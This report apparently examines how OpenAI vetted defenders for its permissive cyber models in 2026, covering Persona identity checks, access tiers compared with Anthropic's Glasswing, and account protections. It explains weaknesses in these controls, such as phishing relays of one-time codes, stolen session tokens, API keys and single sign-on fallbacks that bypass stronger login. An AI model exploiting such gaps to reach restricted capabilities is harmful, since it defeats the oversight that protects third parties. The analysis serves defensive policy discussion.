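Suppose a security firm has a two-week contract to test a hospital's patient portal, and the contract lists three servers. The firm has passed its business check, its administrator has submitted an application in which every statement is true, and OpenAI has approved the firm for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The tester assigned to the job has ten years' experience and has never broken the rules.

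On the third day, the tester asks the model to run an exploit against a server that belongs to a clinic across town. The identity check still holds because the person is the same, and the business check and declaration of purpose are unchanged. The contract is genuine, and the hospital would confirm that the tester is working for it, but the tester has no permission to attack the clinic.

The tester may have mistyped an address, or the hospital may have listed a server that it thought was its own but shares with the clinic. The tester may also have a grudge, or a buyer for the clinic's patient records. The request would look the same in each case, so OpenAI could not tell the cases apart even with a perfect check of the tester's identity.

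The contract is the only item that could have exposed the problem, and only if someone had compared its list of servers with the address in the request. OpenAI could automate that comparison by loading the list into the filter around the model, in line with its June plan for customer-specific safeguards. This would catch the typing error and the attack on the clinic's records, but not the shared server, because the mistake would be in the list itself. It would also miss a tester who stayed within the contract and stole from the hospital.

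OpenAI supports authorised penetration testing and allows customers to test other people's systems with explicit permission, but its onboarding guide limits access to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". A firm that sells penetration tests could reasonably read this as forbidding its entire business. OpenAI may mean only that the firm must not let clients use the model themselves, and it directs companies with external services to a separate partner programme. A testing firm should get written clarification from OpenAI before it starts work.

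### Objections to Persona

Persona became the subject of a public dispute less than two weeks after TAC launched. On 16 February 2026, three researchers who publish under online handles reported finding readable source code for Persona's dashboard on a test site. The code included 269 checks, among them comparing faces with those of politicians and searching for damaging news reports. The researchers objected that people who handed over a passport and a selfie had no idea what might happen to them.

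In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote that the site held no customer data or secrets and that the code was a more readable version of what every visitor's browser already downloads. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard of the report. Harris admitted that Persona had no clear policy on such files for test sites and had paid too little attention to how the exposure would look.

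Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, that the 269 checks were options from which customers choose. The company later told Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) that no customer uses all of them. Song gave more detail about OpenAI in emails that one of the researchers published in full, as Celeste (2026), in *the watchers, pt. 2*:

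- A dedicated Persona service for OpenAI compares names, birthdates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists. It has no facial matching and stores none of the data sent to it.
- OpenAI does not use Persona's check for politically exposed persons, meaning politicians and others in prominent public positions.
- OpenAI keeps data from identity checks for one year, compared with Persona's maximum of three.
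- Persona sends no data that it processes for OpenAI to the financial-crime agencies of the United States or Canada.

Celeste could confirm from public records that the sanctions service had been running since November 2023, but could not verify what it does. Song's replies are specific enough that an audit or a leak could prove them wrong, which makes them more useful than a general assurance. The replies concern OpenAI's use of Persona as a whole and do not mention TAC.

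According to Song, more than 99% of the matches that Persona's customers get against sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons are false, and 20 entries on those lists cause over 40% of the false matches. With only a name, a birthdate and a country, software will often confuse one person with another. Song said that Persona does not recommend fully automating every decision, especially rejections. It isn't public whether OpenAI rejects TAC applicants because of such a match or has a person review it first.

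The privacy objection holds even if Persona behaves well. Gioino also reported that in 2025 hackers obtained the government identity documents of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform, by breaching another supplier. Any firm that keeps copies of passports is a target. Records of TAC applicants are especially attractive targets, since many applicants know how to break into computers and some protect important systems. Before TAC existed, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, called the company's identity checks both intrusive and ineffective.

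Researchers who work under a pseudonym face a particular difficulty because OpenAI accepts only documents with a full name. When critics complained that Song's LinkedIn profile had a verified badge but no photograph, he replied that the purpose of verification was to let people prove they are real without showing themselves to everyone. Similarly, a pseudonymous researcher can pass the check without making their name public. But OpenAI then holds a record that links the name to the account, and anyone who obtained that record could identify the researcher. Celeste asked whether police could get the data of people who fail Persona's screening, and Song had not answered by the time the emails appeared.

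OpenAI also accepts identity documents only from a list of supported countries and territories, though it says it may extend Daybreak to more regions. Applicants with documents from listed countries can still have trouble. In the forum thread *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, one applicant reported more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a Korean national identity card. Celeste had also asked why Persona's code blocked Ukraine alongside countries under sanctions, and got no answer to that either. A skilled and trustworthy defender may therefore have no way to apply because of their location.

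### Failed checks and the August error

Through the summer of 2026, individuals had only one chance to pass verification. In July, a support agent wrote in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals and could not override or explain a result. OpenAI's August help page repeated this rule.

Several applicants were confused when OpenAI refused them after Persona had accepted their documents. This can happen without a technical error, because Persona checks the documents but leaves the decision to its customer, so OpenAI may turn down someone with a valid passport. But an error would look the same to the applicant. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one user asked OpenAI to compare Persona's result with the failure on its own system. Support agents didn't address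 this request and replied that they couldn't change the decision.

Around 19 August, several people with Daybreak Blue found they had lost access. Some had held it for only a day, others for more than a month. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI blamed a technical issue affecting a "limited set of users" and said they would have to verify again. On its help page, OpenAI apologised and said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It invited those people to reapply under the current requirements but did not guarantee approval.

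The wording on the help page suggests that the fault let people in without a proper check, and that OpenAI removed them once it noticed. If so, some of them may never have qualified. Others probably did, but had trouble getting back in. Users in the thread reported that the new check rejected them and that the page locked after three attempts. One person, whose account also appears in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), had been approved for over a month, reapplied on the advice of OpenAI's support team and was then found ineligible. The team said it could not restore the earlier result.

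These complaints come from people who chose to post, so they do not show how often the process failed or how many rejections were wrong. They do show what happens when a provider makes a mistake under a rule that forbids appeals. OpenAI had to make an exception for the people it had harmed, but it gave its support staff no power to correct individual cases.

By late November OpenAI had dropped its statement that there were no retries or appeals. Applicants can now try again if the verification page offers another attempt. Support staff still cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it, and OpenAI describes no way to appeal. People affected by the August error must still reapply, with no promise of success. Anthropic also uses Persona, and its *Identity verification on Claude* mentions looking at verification records to review an appeal.

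The provider could avoid much of this trouble with modest effort. It could tell applicants whether they failed on the document, the region or their eligibility, without revealing how it detects fraud. It could keep a record of earlier approvals, so that its own errors do not force honest users to reapply from scratch. It could also let a trained reviewer overturn a rejection. Impostors might try to deceive the reviewer, so the reviewer should require fresh evidence before changing a result. A determined attacker can try again with somebody else's passport, but without such a review, a defender whom the software wrongly rejects may have no recourse.

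## Choosing who gets access first

OpenAI limited the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders "responsible for securing critical infrastructure" who needed it for specialised, authorised work. If a power company only wanted to rank its known vulnerabilities, OpenAI would have directed it to GPT-5.5 with TAC, because that work isn't specialised. A firm that tested online shops with their owners' permission would not have qualified, even though its work was specialised and authorised, because online shops aren't critical infrastructure.

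### A rule without a definition

OpenAI published neither a definition of critical infrastructure nor a list of admitted organisations with the preview. A water utility clearly belongs in the category, but it is less clear whether the company that writes its control software or the contractor that monitors its network also does. OpenAI's April policy paper lists infrastructure operators separately from security platforms, cloud companies and defenders of the software supply chain, which suggests a narrow meaning. The May wording is broader, since a vendor or contractor can also be responsible for securing a power grid.

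OpenAI seems to have interpreted the category broadly. On 12 May, Reuters' *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience* (2026) reported that Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and dozens of other European companies were getting the latest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. The article described TAC as serving vital sectors such as finance, telecoms, energy and public services. The companies it named included Sophos, a British security vendor, and Scalable Capital, a German financial services firm whose failure would do much less harm than the failure of a national telephone network. However, the offer covered several models, and Reuters did not specify which company received which.

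When the full version came out on 22 June, OpenAI offered it to verified defenders whose authorised work required its most advanced capabilities, and no longer mentioned infrastructure as a condition. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* described the users as vetted cybersecurity companies and researchers. Either OpenAI had relaxed the rule within seven weeks or it had never applied it strictly, and a testing firm that did not apply in May because it had no infrastructure clients could not tell which.

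### Which partners had the new model

OpenAI and the companies named in launch coverage made more limited claims about who had GPT-5.5-Cyber than that coverage could suggest. The Decoder listed Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare, Intel, Snyk and SentinelOne as launch partners, which readers could easily take to mean that these companies had the model.

| Company | Statements from April to June 2026 | Access they support |
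|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Joined TAC in April, praised "models like GPT-5.5" in May, and in June was exploring GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for one of its products | GPT-5.5 with TAC |
| Snyk | Was deploying TAC and GPT-5.5 in May | GPT-5.5 with TAC |
| Palo Alto Networks | Joined TAC in April and described early access to GPT-5.5 with TAC | GPT-5.5 with TAC |
| SentinelOne | Said in May that GPT-5.5 helped its analysts | GPT-5.5, probably with TAC |
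| CrowdStrike | Joined TAC in April, but does not appear in the text of the May announcement | TAC, model unclear |
| Intel | Said in May that it "looks forward to partnering" | None confirmed |

None of these statements mentions GPT-5.5-Cyber. The April entries come from OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), which named 17 organisations that had signed up. Cisco's June comment comes from OpenAI's partner page. TAC membership alone did not give access to the top tier.

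CrowdStrike's access to GPT-5.5-Cyber is the hardest to establish. Its *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026) announced the company's selection for TAC together with the release of GPT-5.4-Cyber and spoke of "direct access to these capabilities", so CrowdStrike may well have had that earlier model. In September the company said it would use GPT-5.6-Cyber, beginning with a service that prepares customers for AI-driven attacks. It may also have had GPT-5.5-Cyber, but neither statement establishes this.

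OpenAI said in May that "a smaller set of partners" would study advanced workflows with GPT-5.5-Cyber and that alpha testers had already used it, but it did not name the members of either group. The named organisation most clearly linked to the model is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that worked with OpenAI on testing it before deployment. Because that body was evaluating the model, its involvement doesn't show which defenders had access. For a customer choosing a security vendor in May, a partner's logo was not evidence that the vendor had OpenAI's most permissive model.

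### Why OpenAI started with security vendors

OpenAI works with vendors mainly because one vendor's work can protect many other companies. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw like the one in React Server Components, confirms it with a proof of concept and sends the software's maintainers a suggested patch. A company that checks software components can then keep the vulnerable version out of its customers' new products. A monitoring company can write a rule to detect attempts to exploit the flaw, and a network company can block those attempts before they reach unpatched websites. OpenAI calls the combined effect a "security flywheel".

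The benefit is greatest when the vendor can deploy the protection itself. OpenAI's example is the compromise of axios, a JavaScript package, where the fastest remedy was to keep the bad version out of new software. Blocking attacks on a network gives defenders time, but the flaw remains until somebody installs the patch. A small water utility with old equipment and no security staff could take months to do that.

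This reasoning supports giving vendors GPT-5.5 with TAC more than it helps decide who should get GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 with TAC, the middle tier, to handle most of the work in the flywheel. It saw a role for the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly in vulnerability research, when partners need a working exploit to confirm a finding or report a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI also wanted partners to tell it where it needed tighter evaluation, verification or safeguards. Experienced security companies are good at giving this feedback, but choosing partners for that reason favors capable testers, who may not be the defenders in greatest need.

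In May, vendors' customers had also yet to receive much of the benefit. Axios reported that, before the June changes, approved organisations had mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. A vendor could improve its own product or investigate a flaw, but OpenAI had not yet opened a programme for building the model into services for customers.

### Applying for access or waiting for an invitation

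Anthropic had chosen its first users a month earlier, giving Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the members were 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The often-repeated figure of about 40 seems to leave out the launch partners. Anthropic later put the initial total at roughly 50.

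| | OpenAI's TAC | Anthropic's Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in April 2026 | Defenders apply and OpenAI checks them | Anthropic chooses the organisations |
| Scale | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned | Roughly 50 organisations |
| Main consideration | Identity, trust, intended use and benefit to others | Importance of the software an organisation maintains |
| What others can use | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | No access to Mythos Preview |
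| Likely mistake | Admitting an impostor, or missing defenders who never apply | Overlooking a defender whose importance Anthropic has not recognised |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the owners of the most widely used software to repair it before then. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. If that was right, every extra user added a risk that Anthropic could not control with a filter, so it made sense to start with the users who could each protect the most people.

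Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that the company did not believe it should be among the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". Baker also argued against reserving such help for the Fortune 50, the largest American companies. An application route lets a hospital or a small research team request access even if the provider doesn't already know it. But OpenAI still decides each application, largely by criteria it does not publish, so applicants have little say in how it ranks them.

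An open route gives impostors more chances to be approved and creates more approved accounts for thieves to target. It also favours organisations with staff who follow AI announcements and have time to complete the forms. Invitation keeps the group small enough to supervise closely, but it relies on the provider's knowledge of the world's software and exposes the provider to suspicion of commercial favouritism. For example, Anthropic sold access to Mythos Preview through cloud services run by three of Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. There was a good security reason to include these companies, because they also maintain software that billions of people use, but outsiders had no published criteria for judging the selection.

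Mistakenly excluding a defender is more harmful under Anthropic's method, because a defender outside Glasswing had no access to Mythos Preview, while one outside TAC could still use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. However, Anthropic believed it was restricting a far more capable model, whereas the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly refused fewer requests than a model already on sale.

Despite the disagreement about principle, the first organisations named were similar. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were among both Glasswing's launch partners and the 17 organisations OpenAI named nine days later. Eight of the 17 were banks or investment firms. OpenAI's policy paper, published two weeks after that list, put finance first among the key sectors because banks are prime targets and important to stability. Even so, the list doesn't look like much of a shift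 away from Fortune 50 companies.

### How Glasswing changed

Anthropic has since moved a long way towards applications. On 2 June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding sectors such as power, water and healthcare. This time it measured importance, estimating that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

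A threshold of 100 million is at least specific enough for outsiders to dispute. It suits the makers of widely used software and large networks, but a regional hospital would never reach it. The hospital might benefit from fixes to the software it buys, though flaws in its own setup would remain.

Anthropic did not have full control over who could use its models. In June the US government used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Defenders who had built their work around the model lost access through no fault of their own, and users of any restricted model face the same risk.

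On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced the invitation model with three tiers for which security teams can apply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) set out who qualifies:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. Security teams protecting their own systems can apply, as can smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
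- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing. Only organisations can apply, and they receive Defense Access during a review that may take weeks.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a limited group authorised to test high-risk systems, such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Applicants can learn more from these rules than from those OpenAI published in May, because these connect kinds of organisation to kinds of work. The access tier also made a large difference in Anthropic's test of multistage cyber operations. Under Defense Access, Claude Opus 5.5 was blocked in 46 of 50 attempts and succeeded in the other four. Under Red Team Access, it was never blocked and completed 34 of the 50.

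Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without reapproval for the models they already used. Organisations chosen privately in April therefore still had an advantage in October, when newcomers had to pass a joint review. OpenAI, by contrast, required existing GPT-5.5-Cyber users to get fresh approval for Daybreak Red. This is more trouble for honest users, but it lets the provider correct early decisions.

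Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners and that Anthropic thought the real impact was at least five times higher. Even so, when it launched its Cyber Mission for infrastructure and open-source defenders on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". By then it considered finding flaws the easy part. A provider choosing early users should therefore consider whether those users can verify and repair what the model finds, as well as how important their software is.

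### Reaching customers through vendors

The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI launched on 22 June, allowed vendors to put GPT-5.5 with TAC into the products and services they sell. Customers received the results, but only the vendor had direct access to the model. OpenAI showed the logos of at least 28 partners, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Sophos and several large consultancies.

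On 10 August OpenAI let selected partners use Daybreak Blue or the more permissive Daybreak Red for clients. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) reported 16 named companies, including nine security and services firms and seven technology companies. Partners could now find and exploit weaknesses in a client's systems if the client agreed. The safeguards varied by job and might include a defined testing scope, logging or human oversight, so a client should settle them in the contract before work begins.

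OpenAI's partner page, *Daybreak Defense Network*, distinguishes two arrangements as of late 2026. In a product integration, the model runs in the background and the customer sees a bounded result. CrowdStrike, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to rank cloud risks and suggest fixes. In a managed service, the vendor's trained staff operate the model and give the customer the outcome.

Anthropic reached the same design in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly. Someone who receives only a suggested patch can't ask for an exploit instead. This design suits small organisations that can't run such models safely, and it spares the provider from vetting thousands of them. Milan Patel of Sophos described the customers as "organizations unable to deploy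 these models on their own".

The drawback is that customers must buy from an approved vendor and depend on its product, so they cannot freely investigate suspicions it was not built to handle. Large vendors can work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* reported that CrowdStrike adopted GPT-5.6-Cyber and joined Anthropic's marketplace within hours. A small security firm, however, may struggle to join either network. OpenAI invites firms to submit their interest and contacts those whose work it considers a good fit, but it does not guarantee admission or access to a model.

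### Governments at home and abroad

OpenAI opened TAC to vetted US federal, state and local agencies in late April 2026. It had already held a workshop in Washington where staff from the Pentagon, the White House and other parts of the federal government tried its latest model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* noted that OpenAI's plan did not specify which governments would join, but its references to "the US and its allies" suggested that American agencies might come first.

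By September OpenAI had a much simpler rule for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised Blue to every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States, at half the commercial price. A town council could now predict whether it would get Blue, which few applicants could have done in the spring. Government bodies could also request Daybreak Red, but OpenAI still decided on Red access separately and charged full price, which may matter to smaller agencies that need realistic attack tests.

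Quartz (2026) reported in May that OpenAI would extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, and that the European Commission considered its talks with Anthropic less advanced. In The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed the offer, but the Commission had not decided which EU bodies would use the model. The Decoder also criticized European regulators' dependence on companies volunteering access to the systems those regulators were supposed to oversee.

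By 22 June OpenAI had TAC partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions including ENISA. Axios also listed Poland. These partnerships covered the whole programme, so some of these governments may not have had GPT-5.5-Cyber. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine to protect civilian systems. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025.

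Some of these users have reported results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* credits ENISA with finding four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, all since fixed. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers. Its researchers tested the findings on real devices, and the manufacturer released fixes that stopped attacks the team had observed. These are selected successes, but results like these justify early access because everyone who runs the repaired software benefits.

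The governments OpenAI named are all allies or close partners of the United States, which fits its plan to work with "trusted democratic allies". None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Those regions will benefit from some of the fixes, because routers and open-source software are much the same everywhere, but their governments get less help securing their own systems.

### The billion-dollar subsidy and the charge of favouritism

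On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to defenders with limited resources in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It gave priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The offer started in the United States, with partner countries to follow. OpenAI also reported that thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. That is a large increase on the spring, although one organisation may have several workspaces. OpenAI did not give separate totals for Blue and Red.

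Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reported that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, so a utility cannot use it to replace an obsolete controller or pay an engineer from another company. OpenAI also includes training and technical help, and it began a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among thousands of American public bodies. Help Net Security noted that OpenAI had not given the size of the first group. As with other routes, OpenAI's form *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest does not guarantee eligibility or funding.

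These steps are relevant to the objection that early access favours large firms. The objection was largely correct about who got access first in the spring. OpenAI named global banks and leading security vendors on 16 April, and the billion-dollar offer came 20 weeks later. In between, attackers hit American water systems, and OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. Small utilities needed protection during those weeks as much as banks did, and probably had fewer staff to provide it.

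The objection leaves out some early help for smaller defenders. Individuals could apply to TAC from February. In April OpenAI committed $10 million in credits, with the first grants going to specialist firms such as Socket, Semgrep and Trail of Bits. OpenAI acknowledged in its policy paper that many small hospitals, schools and water utilities could not operate these models themselves, and planned to reach them through security vendors and public programmes. A tested patch from a vendor may help an organisation with no security team more than an account would.

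The later steps address the objection much better for Daybreak Blue than for the permissive models. Government bodies now have a clear route to Blue, and poorer organisations may get it at reduced cost. Red still goes to approved organisations and selected partners, and the first companies to work with it gain experience and products to sell. There is a security reason to be strict at that level, but an organisation's size is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. A provider could reserve some early places for small specialist teams and for organisations that serve poorer utilities, and apply the same checks to them as to a large vendor.

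The $1 billion offer will be better judged by how much of it small defenders use, and how many flaws they repair with it, than by its size. OpenAI aims for them to use the credits within six months, by about March 2027. The announcement includes no terms for access after that, so a town that comes to rely on the subsidy may then have to pay for access itself or give it up.

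## Securing approved accounts

OpenAI's identity checks establish who applied for an account but not who uses it later. Someone who takes over a verified defender's account inherits its permissions. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* (2025), Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, raised this weakness about OpenAI's earlier checks on software developers. She said verifying accounts was not enough because criminals would get into a computer as it logged in and hijack it.

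Stealing an account may also be easier than getting one approved. A thief may only need to fool one approved person with an email, while an impostor who applies needs a convincing identity document and, for the top tier, usually an organisation that can pass a business check.

### Why a passkey defeats a fake login page

Suppose a tester follows an emailed link to a copy of the ChatGPT login page at a slightly different web address. The tester types a password, and the fake page passes it to the real site, which requires a six-digit code. The tester types the code too, and the fake page passes it on within seconds, while it still works, so the attacker is logged in. The real site can't detect that the code came through a fake one, because the code contains nothing about the site where it was typed.

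Phishing-resistant authentication means a login that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. A passkey achieves this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, while the private key stays with the user, either in a phone, computer or password manager or on a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. According to OpenAI's help page on passkeys, the user unlocks it with a face, a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch. A login then works as follows:

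1. The site sends the browser a random challenge.
2. The browser looks for a passkey registered for that site's address and asks the user to unlock it.
3. The device signs a message that covers the challenge and the address of the page the user is visiting.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge and address are its own.

On the fake page, the browser finds no passkey for the address, so the login stops at the second step. Even if an attacker obtained a signature there, the real site would reject it because it covers the wrong address. Passkeys are more dependable than training people to be careful because the tester doesn't have to notice the misspelt address.

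The protection disappears if the site also accepts a password and a texted code, because the fake page can collect those instead. A provider therefore has to offer the stronger method and switch off the weaker ones.

### The rules for the May preview

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) set out the first account rules on 30 April, a week before the preview. From 1 June, individual TAC members who used the company's "most cyber capable and permissive models" had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter setting for personal ChatGPT accounts. Organisations could instead formally declare that they had phishing-resistant authentication as part of their single sign-on, which lets employees log in to outside services through their employer's own system.

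The deadline for individuals came 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's wording did not make clear whether GPT-5.5 with TAC counted as one of the most permissive models. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reported that the setting would become mandatory for TAC members generally, a broader requirement than OpenAI had described.

The setting's help page, OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, gives these changes:

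| Part of the account | With Advanced Account Security |
|---|---|
| Login | Only passkeys and security keys work. Users need at least two, including one that works across devices. |
| Recovery | Email and text-message recovery stop. Users rely on backup passkeys or security keys, or on recovery keys that each work once. |
| Sessions | Users must log in again more often. They get an email alert about logins and can end sessions on other devices. |

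The recovery rules matter because an attacker who controls someone's email account may be able to reset the login without the password. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) adds that attackers often trick support staff into handing over accounts. OpenAI's support team cannot reset the password or add a login method for people who use the setting. Anyone who enters a recovery key must wait 48 hours before the account unlocks, which presumably gives the real owner time to react. But an owner who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

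Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen session token works. A site gives the browser this piece of data after a login to keep the user logged in. Privacy Guides warns that attackers can steal these tokens from a user's machine, and a thief who has one does not need to log in. OpenAI describes the sessions only as shorter, so an outsider can't tell whether a stolen token would last an hour or a week.

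Users can turn the setting off again. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, an individual who did so under the rules in force by late November could lose trusted access and have to repeat the identity check. The rule is sensible because a thief who turns the setting off to weaken a stolen account's login also risks losing its trusted access.

### A company's declaration or a check at login

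Advanced Account Security does not work on accounts that a company manages, so organisations needed another way to secure their accounts. OpenAI runs the login for individuals and can refuse a password, but when an employee uses single sign-on, the employer's system checks the login and sends OpenAI the result. In May, OpenAI accepted the employer's assurance that these checks would withstand phishing.

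A customer's head of security may truthfully declare that staff use passkeys while the company's login system still accepts a texted code from anyone who has left their passkey at home. Its help desk may also reset a login for a caller who knows an employee's date of birth. An attacker could then get in by impersonating an employee to the help desk, a trick that no longer works on OpenAI's own support staff.

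The company's ChatGPT settings can also let an attacker bypass even a strong login system by using an employee's Google account. *Setting up your workspace*, a guide for companies adopting ChatGPT, explains that enabling single sign-on turns off passwords but still lets people log in with Google, Microsoft or Apple accounts. To remove those options for users on its verified domain, the company must enforce single sign-on.

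A provider still has good reasons to accept a declaration. Many large companies already require hardware keys, so a second login scheme for one supplier would add work for little extra security. Central login also lets an employer cut off a departing employee from many services at once. A provider could keep these advantages and also test the declaration, for example by asking to see the login policy and having an approved employee try to log in with a texted code.

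### What "account-level controls" meant

OpenAI promised "account-level controls" for GPT-5.5-Cyber in May but did not list them. They can be partly reconstructed from its help pages from June and August, although some details may have changed after the preview began.

One control tied access to particular people and organisations. In June, OpenAI restricted trusted access to approved internal users and told companies to use an organisation or workspace reserved for internal security work. A company that ran a customer chatbot through its usual OpenAI account needed a separate account for its testers. It had to work with its OpenAI contact to limit access to the right employees.

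By August, OpenAI also approved access separately for the API, through which a company's own software calls the model, and the Codex app. Approval for one did not mean that the other was active. API access belonged to the approved organisation, while Codex access belonged to specific user accounts. Codex users had to log in with ChatGPT to reach GPT-5.5-Cyber and could not use an API key, the secret string that identifies a piece of software to OpenAI.

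This separation meant that nobody could use a stolen API key to open GPT-5.5-Cyber in Codex. The API was the weaker route because anyone can copy an API key, just as they can a password. Software sends the key automatically, so nobody is there to touch a security key. If a developer accidentally publishes an API key with some code, even the strictest login rules will not stop a stranger from using it.

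### Hardware keys from September

In September, OpenAI extended the rule from users of the most permissive models to every individual member and began to require a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members who did not comply could still use ChatGPT, but with standard model access. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys and sells them to OpenAI users at a discount, announced on 1 September that the requirement was live for all TAC members. The announcement was too broad, since organisations had their own procedure. OpenAI also moved the deadline for existing individual users from 1 September, the date on its August help page, to 1 October.

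OpenAI prefers hardware keys because many passkeys can be copied. A password manager may synchronise passkeys across a person's devices, so someone who breaks into it could get them all. A passkey on a qualifying hardware key cannot leave the device. OpenAI requires the key to have current certification under FIDO2, the industry standard for these logins. During registration, it also checks signed information from the key about its model, which engineers also call an attestation. Unlike a company's declaration, this kind of attestation can be verified mathematically. The TrustKey T110 and T120 do not qualify.

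The rule requires users to register one hardware key, but their second login method can be an ordinary passkey, and OpenAI lets them keep such passkeys for logging in. If a passkey alone opens the account with its trusted access intact, an attacker could bypass the hardware key by stealing the passkey from the user's password manager. A careful defender would register two hardware keys and remove any other passkeys, as long as one of the two keys works across devices.

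The cost is modest for most professionals. The Next Web reported that Yubico's two-key bundle costs $68, less than half the retail price. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that shipping keys to users and replacing lost ones takes work, and that keys with only a USB-C plug may not fit every phone.

For some people, eligibility for Advanced Account Security may be a bigger obstacle than price. The feature is unavailable to accounts on a web domain that an employer has verified and claimed, and it may switch off if an account later comes under company management. A tester with individual approval could therefore lose access if their employer's IT department changes how it manages ChatGPT. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace must also meet the individual rules, and OpenAI tells those who cannot enrol to contact support.

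### Switching access on by project and role

An approved organisation must still switch on reduced refusals, and OpenAI's November onboarding guide specifies who can do so:

- For ChatGPT and Codex, an owner of the company's workspace enables them for chosen users or groups. OpenAI recommends leaving Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings and turning it on only for a specific role.
- For the API, an owner of the whole API organisation enables them for a project, a compartment with its own API keys. The owner of a single project cannot do this.

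Default projects are not eligible, so a company must create or choose a separate one. This makes it harder to accidentally reduce refusals for software that nobody has assigned to a project. It also means that companies may no longer need a separate API organisation for their testers, as they did in June.

The arrangement protects against carelessness as well as theft. An employee who moves from security to marketing should lose the testing role, and the reduced refusals that come with it, even if the company remains approved, but someone has to remember to change the role. OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says that workspace owners control membership, identity settings and custom roles. An owner's account can therefore be more valuable to a thief than a tester's.

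### Single sign-on and approved networks

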